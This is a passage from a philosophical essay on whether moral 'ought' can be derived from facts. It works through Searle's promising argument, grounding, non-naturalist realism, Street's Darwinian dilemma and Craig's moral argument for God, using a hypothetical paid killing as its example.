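| 5. Jones ought to pay. | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal, and here they are equal. |

The "right conditions" are that Jones and Smith are together, conscious and able to speak English, and that Jones is serious and knows what he is doing. He must not be drugged, hypnotised, acting in a play or telling a joke. Searle regards all these conditions as matters of fact. He includes obligation in the definition of promising because he thinks it distinguishes a promise from a statement of intention. If Jones had said only that he planned to pay, he would not have committed himself in the same way.

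The phrase "other things being equal" rules out a different kind of exception in each of the last two steps. In the first, Smith might release Jones from the promise, ending his obligation. In the second, Jones might have an earlier obligation that outweighs this one, so he would still have the obligation to Smith but ought not to fulfil it.

Searle stresses that his conclusion is categorical and doesn't depend on what Jones wants. But he also said, in a remark quoted in *The Varieties of Normativity*, that he was concerned with "ought" and not with "morally ought", so his derivation was never meant to show that killing is wrong. If it worked, though, it would refute semantic autonomy, and we could reasonably look for a similar way to derive a verdict on the shooting from the facts about it.

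Searle's derivation would not refute logical autonomy. As Pigden points out, "Jones promised to pay, so Jones ought to pay" is not valid by its form, any more than the inference about Fritz is. Whether the derivation succeeds depends on whether the premises Searle adds are factual or true by definition.

### When other things are not equal

The paid killer is an awkward case for Searle. Suppose the killer, who was sober, serious and fluent in English, told his client, "I hereby promise to shoot her." The five steps then lead to the conclusion that he ought to shoot her, unless the condition "other things being equal" blocks it. Surely it does, because shooting her would be monstrous. But that is a moral judgment, and it is the one we hoped to derive from the facts.

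James and Judith Thomson raised the general objection in a 1964 reply, "How Not to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'". Jones may already have promised the same money to somebody else, or a relative may die without it. "Other things are equal" means that no consideration like these cancels or outweighs the promise. That sounds like a moral claim, and if it is, Searle used a moral premise to reach his "ought".

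Searle foresaw this objection and replied that we don't have to show that nobody could ever give a reason against paying. It is enough that nobody in fact has a reason to give, which is often the case, and then no evaluation is needed. This reply is weak. If "nobody has a reason to give" means only that nobody can think of an objection, it is a descriptive claim, but it doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because everyone may have overlooked something important. If it means that there is no good reason against paying, it may guarantee the conclusion, but it is plainly normative.

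His other reply is better. We can move the troublesome phrase into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden agrees that this is still a substantive claim and that the Thomsons' objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument. He compares it with "You ought to obey the sovereign's commands." You don't have to do anything under that claim until the sovereign commands something, but people have still disagreed about it.

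*Searle's derivation of promissory obligation* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) sets out the improved version that Searle published in 1969. The conclusion is now only that Jones ought to pay "as regards that obligation", so other obligations no longer block it. By the same reasoning, the killer ought to shoot the woman as regards his obligation to his client. Some people will accept this and add that the obligation is heavily outweighed. Others will say that a promise to kill an innocent person creates no obligation at all. Even if they are wrong, they don't seem to have misunderstood the word "promise".

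### Has the deriver already joined in?

Hare thought that the moral premise enters earlier, between Jones's words and his obligation. Hare (1984), in *Gra w obiecywanie*, the Polish translation of his 1964 paper "The Promising Game", makes the point with baseball. By the rules, a player who meets certain conditions is out, and a player who is out has to leave the field. "In baseball, a player who meets these conditions has to leave the field" is true by definition, because a game with different rules would not be baseball. Without "in baseball", the sentence is a rule about what to do on the field, and no such rule is true merely because of how people use words.

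Searle needs the corresponding sentence about promises, that anyone who says "I hereby promise" in the right conditions places himself under an obligation. Hare argues that this sentence seems true by definition only because "promise" changes meaning between the steps. If promising is just saying certain words in certain conditions, then the facts show that Jones promised, but it doesn't follow from the definition that he has an obligation. If promising is placing oneself under an obligation, then promises bind by definition, but the facts about what Jones said no longer show that he made one.

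To show what is missing, Hare imagines a society that has the word "obligation" but no way of taking on an obligation by speaking. Its members think, for example, that parents ought to feed their children. Someone proposes a new phrase, "I hereby place myself under an obligation." The others can't see how saying this could oblige anyone to do anything. To win them over, he has to persuade them to accept a new principle, that people ought to do whatever they say they place themselves under an obligation to do. If they accept it, they will have new duties as well as a new way of talking, so Hare concludes that the principle is a moral one.

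In a related objection from the same year, *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, Flew (1964) distinguishes a detached report of how a group uses a word from a participant's unreserved use of it. For example, an outsider can say whom a religious community calls an "infidel", and why, without condemning anyone. Similarly, we could say that Jones did what people who accept the institution of promising call "promising". Flew admits that it would be perverse not to accept an institution that any tolerable human life requires, but the "ought" still follows only for people who accept it.

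Searle answers that "Ought we to have an institution of promising?" is a real question, asked from outside the institution, while "Ought people to keep their promises?", asked from inside it, is as empty as "Are triangles three-sided?" He also denies that his steps merely report what English speakers believe. An anthropologist could make a parallel argument that ends with "according to them, he ought to pay", but that would not show that the original argument, taken literally, is invalid.

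That is true, but Hare and Flew can accept it. They say that anyone who asserts "he promised" in the full, binding sense has already accepted the institution of promising, and that no one has to accept it because of the facts about Jones's words. Hare points out that "property" would have no use unless many people accepted rules about ownership, but an anarchist who rejects those rules can still use the word perfectly well.

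Searle replies to critics who say that "promise" is itself an evaluative word by pointing out that what Jones said and what his words mean are both plain facts. If these facts entail that he promised, and "he promised" is evaluative, then the critics have conceded that an evaluation can be derived from facts in a single step. But the critics can deny the entailment. Sikora (1975) agrees that anyone who has promised has at least some obligation to do what he promised, but denies that we can determine on purely factual grounds that someone has promised.

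Searle's later work makes this harder for him to resist. In the 1990s he argued that social institutions, including language, exist because people collectively accept them, and that every institutional fact involves rights or obligations. Tsohatzidis points out that on this theory "Jones promised" reports an obligation, and so does "Jones uttered an English sentence", though less obviously. Both statements are therefore evaluative by Searle's own standard, so his derivation does not start from purely descriptive premises.

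A promise might also create an obligation without doing so by definition. *An Essay on Material Necessity* explains that the philosopher Adolf Reinach thought this connection was necessary and knowable without observation, but came from neither the meaning of a word nor man-made rules. If Reinach was right, Jones could not have promised without acquiring some obligation, but semantic autonomy could still be true.

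### Wellington's challenge

Most people accept promising so completely that they hardly notice themselves accepting it. Pigden therefore applies Searle's reasoning to an institution that has died out. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, was trying to pass a bill to give Catholics civil rights. The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused him of hiding a plot against British liberties behind a show of Protestant zeal, and would not apologise. Wellington challenged him to a duel. By issuing a valid challenge, Wellington placed Winchilsea under an obligation to fight or apologise. So Winchilsea was under that obligation, and he ought to have fought or apologised. (In the event he did both. He fired into the air and then apologised.)

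This argument runs just like Searle's, and it also needs an "other things being equal" clause, since a blind or infirm man would not have had to fight. But hardly anyone now believes that Winchilsea had a moral duty to fight or apologise just because somebody had challenged him. Nor did many people at the time, who knew what a challenge was but regarded duelling as barbaric. Pigden concludes that the facts and the meanings of the words establish only what Winchilsea ought to have done according to the rules of duelling. Likewise, if a chess player is in check, it follows that he ought to get out of it, but only according to the rules of chess.

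If promising works in the same way, it follows only that Jones ought to pay under the rules of promising. This "ought" has the same standing as the "ought" in the rule about which fork to use. To reach a moral conclusion, we also need the premise that people morally ought to do what the rules of promising require, and that premise is a moral principle.

Pigden uses the radical philosopher William Godwin as an example of someone who understood promising but denied that promises create duties. Godwin argued in 1793 that if a man has promised to do something just, he ought to do it because it is just, and if he has promised to do something unjust, he ought not to do it at all, so the promise makes no difference. His view was eccentric, but he obviously knew what a promise was. Pigden infers that the duty to keep promises is not a truth of meaning, because nobody can deny a truth of meaning without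 misunderstanding something.

This inference has the same weakness as Moore's argument, because Godwin might have denied a truth of meaning that was not obvious. But that defence does little to help Searle, who thinks the duty to keep promises is as obvious as the fact that a triangle has three sides. Even with that defence, he would still have to explain why the word "promise" creates real duties and the word "challenge" does not.

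Searle did offer an explanation, because he saw that his view might allow any institution to impose obligations on anyone. He said the notion of an obligation is essentially contractual, so a person can have an obligation only if he has in some way accepted it. Jones accepted his by promising. Winchilsea never agreed to fight whoever challenged him, so Wellington's challenge placed him under no obligation.

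Pigden calls this supposed truth about obligation "a convenient fiction". In Greek legend, Orestes had an obligation to avenge his father by killing his mother, and another not to kill her because she was his mother. He had consented to neither. Hume observed that people in Persia, China, France and Spain believed they were born owing obedience to their princes, whether they agreed to it or not. They may have been mistaken, but their belief made sense. If consent were part of the meaning of "obligation", it would have been a kind of nonsense, like a belief in married bachelors.

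Searle's answer would also be a poor basis for condemning the paid killer. The killer never agreed not to shoot the woman, and his only agreement was with his client. If every obligation requires consent, he had no obligation to spare her. Searle could still say that he ought to have spared her, but the derivation from promises would not support that "ought".

### Hume's definition of virtue

Hume tried to derive the premise that Searle lacks, that people morally ought to keep their promises. On Pigden's reading, Hume's famous paragraph asserted only logical autonomy, and Hume himself went on to get from "is" to "ought" using what he took to be definitions. By these definitions, a trait is a virtue if it gives a suitably qualified spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and we have an obligation to do something if neglecting it would displease us in a certain way. A qualified spectator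 takes a general point of view and is not misled by factual errors or false religion. Such spectators approve of keeping promises and disapprove of breaking them, and their approval may grow once Hume has explained where promising came from and how useful it is. It follows that keeping promises is a virtue and that we ought, on the whole, to do it.

Unlike Searle's argument, this one extends easily to the paid killing. Informed spectators who take a general point of view disapprove of shooting a stranger for money. By Hume's definitions, the killer's willingness to do this was a vice, and he had an obligation not to shoot. That holds even if he never promised anything, and his lack of remorse doesn't matter, because the verdict depends on the spectators.

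Qu denies that Hume meant the link between approval and virtue as a definition, but Hume's wording gives some support to both readings. In the passage Pigden quotes, Hume calls his view a "hypothesis" and immediately afterwards says that it "defines" virtue.

If Hume's statements about virtue and vice are definitions, they are false. Pigden objects that an informed human spectator who takes the general point of view could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. Imagine a people whose calmest and best-informed members approve of killing strangers for money. If Hume's definition were correct, saying that they approve of a vice would be a contradiction. But most of us would say this about them, and we would not be contradicting ourselves.

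A defender of Hume could require more of the spectators, such as sympathy with the victim. But as long as the added requirements are psychological, we can still sensibly ask whether spectators who meet them are right. The defender could instead require that the spectators judge well. The definition would then be hard to fault, but we would have to know which moral judgments are good before we could tell who qualified, so we would no longer be starting from facts alone.

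The theorems about logical autonomy cover all descriptive premises, but the case for semantic autonomy rests mainly on the failure of the definitions proposed so far, so someone may yet think of a better one. The failure of Hume's definitions also does not show that he was wrong to connect vice with disapproval. The spectators' disapproval might be good evidence that the shooting was bad, or even what makes it bad, without being what "bad" means.

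## Do moral facts hold because of ordinary facts alone?

Someone who asks why the paid killing was wrong may want to know what made it wrong, rather than a proof or a definition. The obvious answer is that it was wrong because the killer ended the life of a woman who wanted to live, and did it for money. Philosophers now call the relation expressed by this kind of "because" grounding. Berker (2015), in *The Unity of Grounding*, maintains that the notion is no more obscure than the word "because".

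Grounding differs from causation. In *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, Berker gives the example of a boy who can't legally vote because he is only eight. His age grounds his ineligibility, but doesn't cause it in the way that a bullet causes a wound. Grounds can be full or partial. Being crimson is enough to make a ball red, but it is only part of what makes the ball red and round.

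If the ordinary facts about the shooting fully ground its wrongness, then in one sense an "ought" does come from an "is", even if we cannot derive it by logic or from definitions.

### Is the explanation complete?

*Grounding and Normative Explanation* (Väyrynen 2013) describes two common ideas that seem to conflict. One is that moral facts depend on other facts. When an act is wrong, something about it makes it wrong. If the facts about the shooting explained only part of its wrongness, some other moral fact might have to explain the rest, and we would then have to ask what explained that fact. So it seems that ordinary facts must sometimes explain a moral fact completely.

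The other idea is that they never do. Applied to the paid killing, the argument for it runs like this:

1. Suppose the shooting was wrong because he killed an unwilling person for money.
2. This explains the wrongness only if killing an unwilling person for money is the kind of thing that makes an act wrong.
3. It is a moral fact that this kind of thing makes acts wrong.
4. The fact that he killed an unwilling person for money doesn't explain that moral fact.
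5. So the explanation is incomplete until we add a further moral fact.

The same reasoning seems to work for any moral fact and any set of ordinary facts.

Väyrynen points out a gap in the argument. One fact may explain another only when some condition holds, even though that condition is not part of the explanation. But he thinks the explanation still seems incomplete. Someone who denies that there are any moral facts could hear everything about the shooting and still ask why the killer ought not to have fired. Repeating the facts would not answer the question, but saying that they were reasons not to fire would at least begin to.

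This may show only that the explanation would not persuade him. A person who doesn't know that crimson is a shade of red could ask why a crimson ball is red. Repeating that it is crimson would not help him, but its crimson color is still all that makes it red.

Maguire defends the second idea, metaphysical autonomy, in *Grounding the autonomy of Ethics* (2015). On this thesis about grounding, ethical facts never hold wholly because of non-ethical ones. He argues that this thesis is what matters to metaethics, and that philosophers who discuss "is" and "ought" have mistakenly concentrated on logic. He also defends the converse thesis that any fact that holds even partly because of an ethical fact is itself ethical.

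Maguire's thesis requires sorting facts into ethical and non-ethical, and Prior's tea-drinking example shows why this needs care. Assume it is false that every New Zealander ought to be shot. Then the fact that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot holds entirely because tea-drinking is common in England. The thesis therefore implies that this either/or fact is not ethical, even though the sentence stating it contains "ought".

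Singa Behrens objects that Maguire relies on controversial assumptions about how to sort facts, and that these assumptions deprive the thesis of substance. If we could answer every counterexample by reclassifying the fact, the thesis would tell us very little. *The Autonomy of Normativity* (Behrens 2026) proposes instead that we ask, roughly, whether the normative part of a claim matters to the grounding. In the tea-drinking case it doesn't, so the example doesn't threaten the thesis however we classify it. In the paid killing, "wrong" is what we are trying to explain, so both versions of the thesis imply that the ordinary facts do not explain it completely.

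### Do moral principles add anything?

The obvious candidate for the missing fact is a general principle, such as "it is wrong to kill an unwilling person for money". Berker argues that no such principle is part of what makes a particular act wrong. If the principle is that killing an unwilling person for money *makes* an act wrong, then by its own content the killing is already enough, and the principle is redundant. If the principle is only that all such killings are wrong, in every possible circumstance, then it describes a pattern, and patterns of this kind don't explain their instances. For example, the fact that everything red and round is red doesn't help explain why a particular red, round ball is red. Berker concludes that moral principles summarize explanations and play no part in them.

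Enoch replies in *How Principles Ground* that there are two kinds of grounding. The killing could be the full *normative* ground of the wrongness, as stated in the principle, while the killing and the principle together are its *metaphysical* ground. The law seems to work this way. Parking on a double yellow line is the whole of a driver's offence, but it would not be an offence without the traffic regulations.

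Berker had considered this defence. If the two kinds of grounding are unrelated, it is a mystery why they fit together so neatly. The natural way to relate them is to treat normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned. But then a principle about what normatively grounds wrongness is partly about itself, and Berker thinks this circularity is no better than the redundancy.

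His argument makes it plausible that the facts about the shooting are all that made it wrong. A reader may still wonder why such facts can make anything wrong. Väyrynen distinguishes explanations that concern the "bearers" of normativity from those that concern its "sources". "He killed her for money" is an explanation of the first kind, because it identifies the features of the act that count against it. Some philosophers also want an explanation of the second kind, which would show where the "counting against" comes from. Non-naturalists answer that it has no further source.

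### Objective morality without God

Derek Parfit, Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg have defended non-natural moral facts without appealing to God. On their view, it is simply true that the killer ought not to have fired, whatever anyone thinks, and this truth has authority over him by its nature. If they are right, "murder is bad" passes all three tests.

Non-naturalists disagree about what moral facts are. Enoch thinks they are a real addition to what the world contains. Parfit thought that there are irreducibly normative truths but that they require no strange extra part of reality, and T. M. Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons* (2014) argues that such truths are compatible with a scientific view of the world. Shafer-Landau compares moral properties to a statue, which consists entirely of clay but is not the same thing as the clay. If he is right, moral facts may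 hold wholly because of ordinary facts, so not every self-described non-naturalist has to accept metaphysical autonomy.

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch gives an influential argument that normative facts exist. Physicists are justified in believing in electrons because electrons are indispensable to explaining the world. Enoch thinks that normative truths are indispensable to deliberation in a similar way. A student choosing between law school and a philosophy degree is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, not just picking one as she might pick among identical boxes of cereal. She therefore assumes that there is an answer and that her choosing doesn't create it. People can't give up deliberating the way they can give up astrology, since they would have to deliberate about whether to do so. Enoch concludes that we are justified in believing in whatever is indispensable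 to deliberation.

A natural objection is that people may need to believe something that isn't true. A climber may need to believe he can make a jump, but that need is no evidence that he can. Enoch answers that the case for electrons has the same weakness, because the universe might not have any good explanation. That is a fair point, but physicists can also test their beliefs about electrons by prediction, and nobody can test an "ought" that way. Another objection is that the student may only need to know what she wants most. But she can also ask whether what she wants is worth wanting, and Enoch thinks that in asking this she again assumes there is an answer that her desires don't settle.

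Even if the argument works, it shows only that there are truths about what people have reason to do. It doesn't show that anyone has a reason to spare a stranger, so it can't establish by itself that the paid killing was wrong. The killer may deliberate carefully about where to stand and still see no reason to spare his victim. Non-naturalists therefore also rely on nearly everyone's conviction that what he did was wrong.

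### Two identical killings

Suppose a second man shoots another woman in circumstances exactly like those of the first killing, down to the fee and the victim's last thoughts. It would make no sense to say that only one of the killings was wrong. Hare made the same point in 1952 about two identical paintings, arguing that one could not be good if the other was not. He also argued that if St Francis was a good man, then anyone who behaved exactly as he did in exactly the same circumstances was good too. Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the ordinary, meaning that there can be no moral difference without some ordinary difference.

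Non-naturalists think wrongness is something quite different from pain, death and intention. That makes it hard for them to explain why two killings that are alike in all these respects can't differ in wrongness. If wrongness simply consisted in ordinary facts, this would need no explanation.

Van Doorn (2023), in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths*, describes a reply given by Wielenberg, Parfit and Enoch. They say the ordinary facts *make* the killing wrong, so any killing with the same ordinary facts is wrong too. But if the ordinary facts alone made it wrong, it would be hard to see how wrongness could be so different from them. Many non-naturalists therefore say the killing is wrong partly because of a moral law that killing of this kind is wrong.

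The law explains why the two killings match, but we can ask whether the law itself could have been different. If it could, there might have been a world just like ours in which killing strangers for money was innocent, and most people find that incredible. If it could not, non-naturalists have to accept a necessary truth that nothing explains. They can answer that everyone has to accept some unexplained truth of this kind. Heathwood (2012), in *Could Morality Have a Source?*, argues that theories which trace morality to human nature, agreements or God also rely on moral truths that rest on nothing further. For example, someone who thinks moral duties come from agreements seems to need the principle that people ought to keep their agreements. This is a good reply to those theories, but a naturalist who thinks wrongness just *is* some ordinary property will deny needing any such principle.

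Critics such as Melis Erdur and Max Hayward raise another objection to adding moral laws. They argue that genocide is wrong because of the suffering and death, not because of how some property without any effects is distributed. Suppose a woman finds her partner in pain and then learns that no non-natural properties exist. It would be bizarre for her to conclude that she has no reason to comfort him, but Parfit's view that nothing would matter if there were only natural facts would imply this.

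Some non-naturalists reply that they never meant their properties and laws to be among the things that make acts wrong. They hold that the suffering makes genocide wrong, and that this is objectively true. This is a much more attractive account of genocide, and it agrees with Berker's view of principles. Van Doorn objects that non-naturalists cannot give this reply and also explain the match between the two killings by a law that helps to make them wrong. I see no way for them to do both without something like Enoch's two kinds of grounding.

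### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that if there are stance-independent moral facts, it is a mystery how anyone could know them. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to care for their children and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked their young. Selection shaped the simpler inclinations from which moral judgments grew, rather than producing the judgments directly. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that this history is partly speculative and that her argument depends on it being roughly right.

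She then asks how this influence is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, trusting our moral judgments would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our judgments might be true, but only by luck. Careful reflection would not fix this, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection influenced them all.

Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Parfit suggested something similar when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's neck. Street replies that this is a poor scientific hypothesis because a simpler one explains the same judgments. Ancestors who thought they had reason to feed their children fed them and so had more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. On this account, moral judgments prompted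 useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. She concludes that values depend on our attitudes, and has developed a constructivist theory of how they do.

Street's opponents can say that the verdict on the paid killing doesn't look like a product of natural selection. It is easy to see why evolution would make people protect their relatives, but harder to see why it would make them care about a stranger they will never meet. Perhaps evolution gave us intelligence, and intelligence led us to see that strangers matter too. Street would answer that people reached this conclusion by extending values they already had.

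Critics also often say that Street's argument proves too much, as Berker's handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) reports, because it would refute realism about reasons for belief too. It is much harder to accept that our reasons for belief, about evolution for example, depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do.

Enoch and Wielenberg have tried to explain the match between our values and the moral facts without supposing that selection tracked those facts. Enoch assumes that survival is, on the whole, good. Selection led our ancestors to value survival and what promotes it, so it pushed them towards true judgments even though the truth of those judgments played no part in the process. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues similarly that one side of the dilemma is harmless to realists if a certain normative claim is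 true, and the other if it is false. The claim that pain is bad illustrates the idea. If it is true, evolution has led us to at least one important truth. If it is false, we are badly mistaken about value, and realists should admit it.

These replies show that realists don't have to believe in an astonishing coincidence if their values are roughly correct. But the replies give no independent reason to think those values are correct. Intelligent lions could assume that killing a rival's cubs is good and justify their values in the same way.

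### Which "ought" should the killer follow?

Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers have greatly exaggerated the difficulties of moral realism. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) he proposes to treat moral language like any other language unless someone gives a good reason not to. On his preferred theory of properties, every meaningful predicate picks out a property, and two predicates pick out the same property if they necessarily apply to the same things. So if torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, torturing children for fun and *wrongly* torturing children for fun are the same property under two descriptions. By the same reasoning, the fact that such torture is wrong is the same fact as 7 being prime, since both hold in every possible world, a result Williamson calls "strange, but true".

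On this view, moral and ordinary facts differ only in how we think about them, so there is no connection between two kinds of fact to explain. But the view also treats necessarily equivalent facts as the same fact, so we can no longer say that one holds because of the other. Anyone who is sure that an act is wrong because it is torture, and not torture because it is wrong, has to treat this as a point about which description is more illuminating.

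Williamson's *Good as usual* (2025), which brings together and expands his work on value, argues that realism in his sense is easy to establish. "All good actions are good actions" contains an evaluative word and is true whatever anyone's attitudes are, though he admits that this is "a rather cheap way" to establish realism. A more serious example is that torturing for fun is wrong. If that is necessarily true, it too is true whatever our attitudes are. Street had imagined communities whose attitudes attach the word "good" to different properties, and she saw no independent standard for deciding whose use is better. Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths about different properties.

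Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees that realism is easy to establish in this way, but thinks it leaves out what many realists wanted. Suppose another community has a word, "ought-twin", which it uses to guide action just as we use "ought". The two words mostly apply to the same acts, but people ought-twin to carry out any killing for which they have accepted a fee. A paid killer could know all the facts about both, including that he ought not to fire but ought-twin to fire, and still have to decide what to do.

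He ought to follow "ought", but he also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin", so this doesn't settle which to follow. A theory of language wouldn't help either, since he isn't asking what the English word "ought" refers to.

Some realists reply that "ought" marks a real division in the world, while "ought-twin" marks an arbitrary one. Eklund has a good answer. Suppose two communities call different foods "tasty", and one community's word picks out all the foods that contain a certain chemical element. Its word marks the more natural division, but that is no reason to think the community has better taste. If realists mean that "ought" marks the division we *ought* to respect, people who use "ought-twin" can contend that their word marks the division we *ought-twin* to respect. Realists could instead deny that "ought-twin" picks out any property at all. Clarke-Doane answers with Simon Blackburn's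 remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

A more promising reply is that deciding what to do is the same as deciding what one ought to do, so a man who knows he ought not to fire has no further question about whether to fire. Clarke-Doane responds that if "settling" the question is a factual relation between knowledge and decision, there will also be a "settling-twin" relation. If settling is a commitment or intention, something other than a fact settles the question.

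Clarke-Doane does not deny that the killer really ought not to fire, or that he has most reason not to. So the problem doesn't refute an authoritative "ought" if authority only means giving a person real reason to comply. It threatens the more ambitious view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others, which Eklund calls ardent realism. For any fact an ardent realist cites in support of "ought", there seems to be a similar fact that supports "ought-twin".

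Clarke-Doane thinks that only people who deny that "what ought I to do?" is a question about a fact can escape the problem. On their view, answering it means forming an intention, and the killer cannot both fire and hold his fire. Eklund disagrees, arguing in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) that expressivism offers no way out that other views don't already offer.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need to know moral facts to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, they need to know that he is drowning, that they can reach him and that he will die if they don't. They don't also have to know that helping would be good. Similarly, a man who is offered money to shoot a stranger could refuse just because she wants to live. A non-naturalist can accept this, since he too can say that her wanting to live is the reason not to shoot her. But he adds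 that it would be a reason even for a man who didn't care.

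## Would God supply the missing standard?

Secular non-naturalists think that the killer ought not to have fired, whatever he wanted, and that this needs no further source. Many people find that hard to accept. They think that if a rule binds a man who has no interest in following it, someone with the right to bind him must have made it, and that only God could have made such a rule for everyone.

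### Craig's moral argument

William Lane Craig, an American philosopher and Christian apologist, turns this thought into an argument for God's existence, which he sets out in Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 19)* (2023):

1. Without God, nothing would be objectively good or bad, and nobody would have objective duties.
2. Some things are objectively good or bad, and people do have objective duties.
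3. So there is a God.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Craig uses "objective" to mean only that something does not depend on people's opinions. The Holocaust would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed or killed everyone who disagreed with them.

Craig says he got the second premise from students. He used to tell university audiences that nothing has objective value without God, and they would answer that some things really are wrong. The paid killing would be an example.

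Craig defends the first premise separately for values and duties. On values, he asks why human beings would matter if they were accidental products of evolution on a speck of dust. He argues that natural selection can explain why humans cooperate, as it explains why baboons do, but that this doesn't make human morality true. He quotes Darwin's remark that if people had been reared like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On duties, he points out that a lion that kills a zebra does not murder it. He thinks that if humans are only animals and nobody has given them a law, a man who defies the morality of the herd is merely being unfashionable.

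None of this means that atheists behave badly or can't tell right from wrong. The humanist Paul Kurtz once objected to Craig that millions of unbelievers live decent lives. Craig agrees that they do. He claims that morality depends on God, not on belief in God.

A better objection is that humans are more than animals in the relevant sense. *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism* (Wielenberg, 2009) points out that atheists can believe both that humans evolved by accident and that they reason, suffer, fall in love and set themselves goals. Perhaps these features give people rights and duties. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who debated Craig, said that lions have no duties because they have no conception of what is moral. The paid killer, unlike a lion, could have considered whether it was wrong to shoot.

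Craig replies by asking why harming people should have any moral significance if there is no God. That is a fair question, but it establishes his first premise only if morality needs a foundation outside itself, which Wielenberg denies. To settle the matter, Craig has to show that God would provide the missing standard, and describing how small and accidental humans are doesn't show that.

In a 2018 debate with Wielenberg, Craig defended only the weaker claim that God is the *best* explanation of objective morality, which allows that the killing might be objectively wrong even if there is no God. He said afterwards, in Reasonable Faith's *Moral Debate With Erik Wielenberg, Part One* (2018), that he still believed the stronger claim.

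### A law without a lawgiver

Anscombe (1958) connected duty with God for a different reason. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, she argued that the moral "ought" is a remnant of belief in a divine lawgiver and makes no reasonable sense without that belief.

Anscombe accepted the ordinary uses of "ought", as when we say that a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. But the moral "ought" suggests an absolute verdict, like a court's verdict of guilty. She thought this suggestion came from Christianity, which took from the Torah the idea that God's law requires people to be virtuous. When belief in that law faded, people went on talking about what they were "bound" to do. She compared this to a society that still used the word "criminal" after it had abolished and forgotten criminal law and criminal courts, so that the word might still make people shudder even though nobody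 could say what it meant.

Anscombe was a Catholic, but her argument is not an argument for God's existence. She advised people who do not believe in a divine lawgiver to give up the moral "ought" and call actions "unjust" or "untruthful" instead. Her reason was that Aristotle had managed without any general word for "wrong". An atheist who took her advice could still say the paid killing was unjust.

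She also considered whether anything else could take the lawgiver's place. The norms of a society can be vile. A person can't legislate for himself, just as one person voting alone can't form a majority. Someone who took nature as his lawgiver might conclude that he should eat the weak. A contract binds only people who know they have entered it, and she doubted that any contract implicit in ordinary speech would prohibit murder.

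Part of Anscombe's argument is historical, as *The Moral 'Ought'* points out, but the history alone can't settle the matter. Even if people first understood duty as obedience to God, they may now mean something else by it. Wielenberg, for example, thinks a person's duty is whatever they have decisive moral reasons to do. "He had decisive reason not to shoot her" mentions neither a law nor a judge. Anscombe suspected that philosophers who offered a new meaning for "ought" were only trying to keep its psychological force, but she would have to show this for each proposal.

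### From "God forbids it" to "he ought not to do it"

Suppose that God exists and forbids people to kill strangers for money. "God forbids it" is a descriptive claim because it reports what someone has commanded, just as "the client ordered it" does. Hume's complaint about "is" and "ought" covered arguments that start from the existence of God, and Russell's theorem applies to facts about God as well as physical facts. So God's command does not logically entail that the killer ought not to fire.

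If a command, unlike a demand, must come from someone with the right to give it, then "God commanded it" is already a normative claim, and we need to know what gives God that right. Hare found the same problem in Searle's use of "promise".

The theist therefore needs a bridge principle, such as "people ought to do whatever God commands". If this principle states a duty that people have before God commands anything, then at least one duty does not come from God's commands. If God instead makes the principle true by declaring it, Heathwood argues, this requires a second principle, that God's declaring the first one makes it true. The second principle is also a moral claim, so it needs a source too, and so on without end.

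An audience member at the 2018 debate asked Craig why anyone should obey God's commands. Craig gives two answers in Reasonable Faith's *Highlights From Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part Two* (2018). The first is that God's commands constitute our duties, and the explanation stops there. The second is that God has commanded us to obey all his commands, including that one. Craig thinks this circularity is harmless. But the client could also order the killer to obey all the client's orders, including that one, and the killer would be no more bound than before.

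Anscombe thought the demand for a prior duty to obey divine law was confused. If there were a law and a judge, nobody would need a second verdict on whether to accept the judge's verdict. Similarly, for people who think of morality as divine law, being obliged is being required by that law, so they need no further obligation to obey it. This is a good answer if "ought" means "is required by law". But the killer can ask instead whether he has any reason to do what the law requires, as people can sensibly ask about any legal system.

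Another way to avoid the regress is to say that duties and God's commands are the same thing. Lambert (2020), in *A Debate On God and Morality Book Review*, recommends this to Craig, who leaves open whether duties are identical to commands or only explained by them. If they are identical, no separate moral law has to connect them, just as nothing has to connect water with H2O. This would close the gap between the facts themselves, because the fact that God forbade the shooting would be the fact that the killer had a duty not to shoot. It still wouldn't help anyone derive an "ought" by logic or from the meanings of words, since an atheist can use the word "duty" correctly.

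The claim that our moral duties are identical to God's commands still needs support, since nobody would accept that a hired killer's duties are identical to his client's orders. Theists usually reply that God, unlike the client, is good.

### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask a similar question about the paid killing. Did God forbid it because it was wrong, or was it wrong because God forbade it?

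If God forbade the killing because it was wrong, its wrongness must have come from something other than his command, such as the woman's wish to live. God might still know better than anyone which killings are wrong, and might tell people or punish them. But the standard would not come from God, and the killing could have been wrong even if there were no God.

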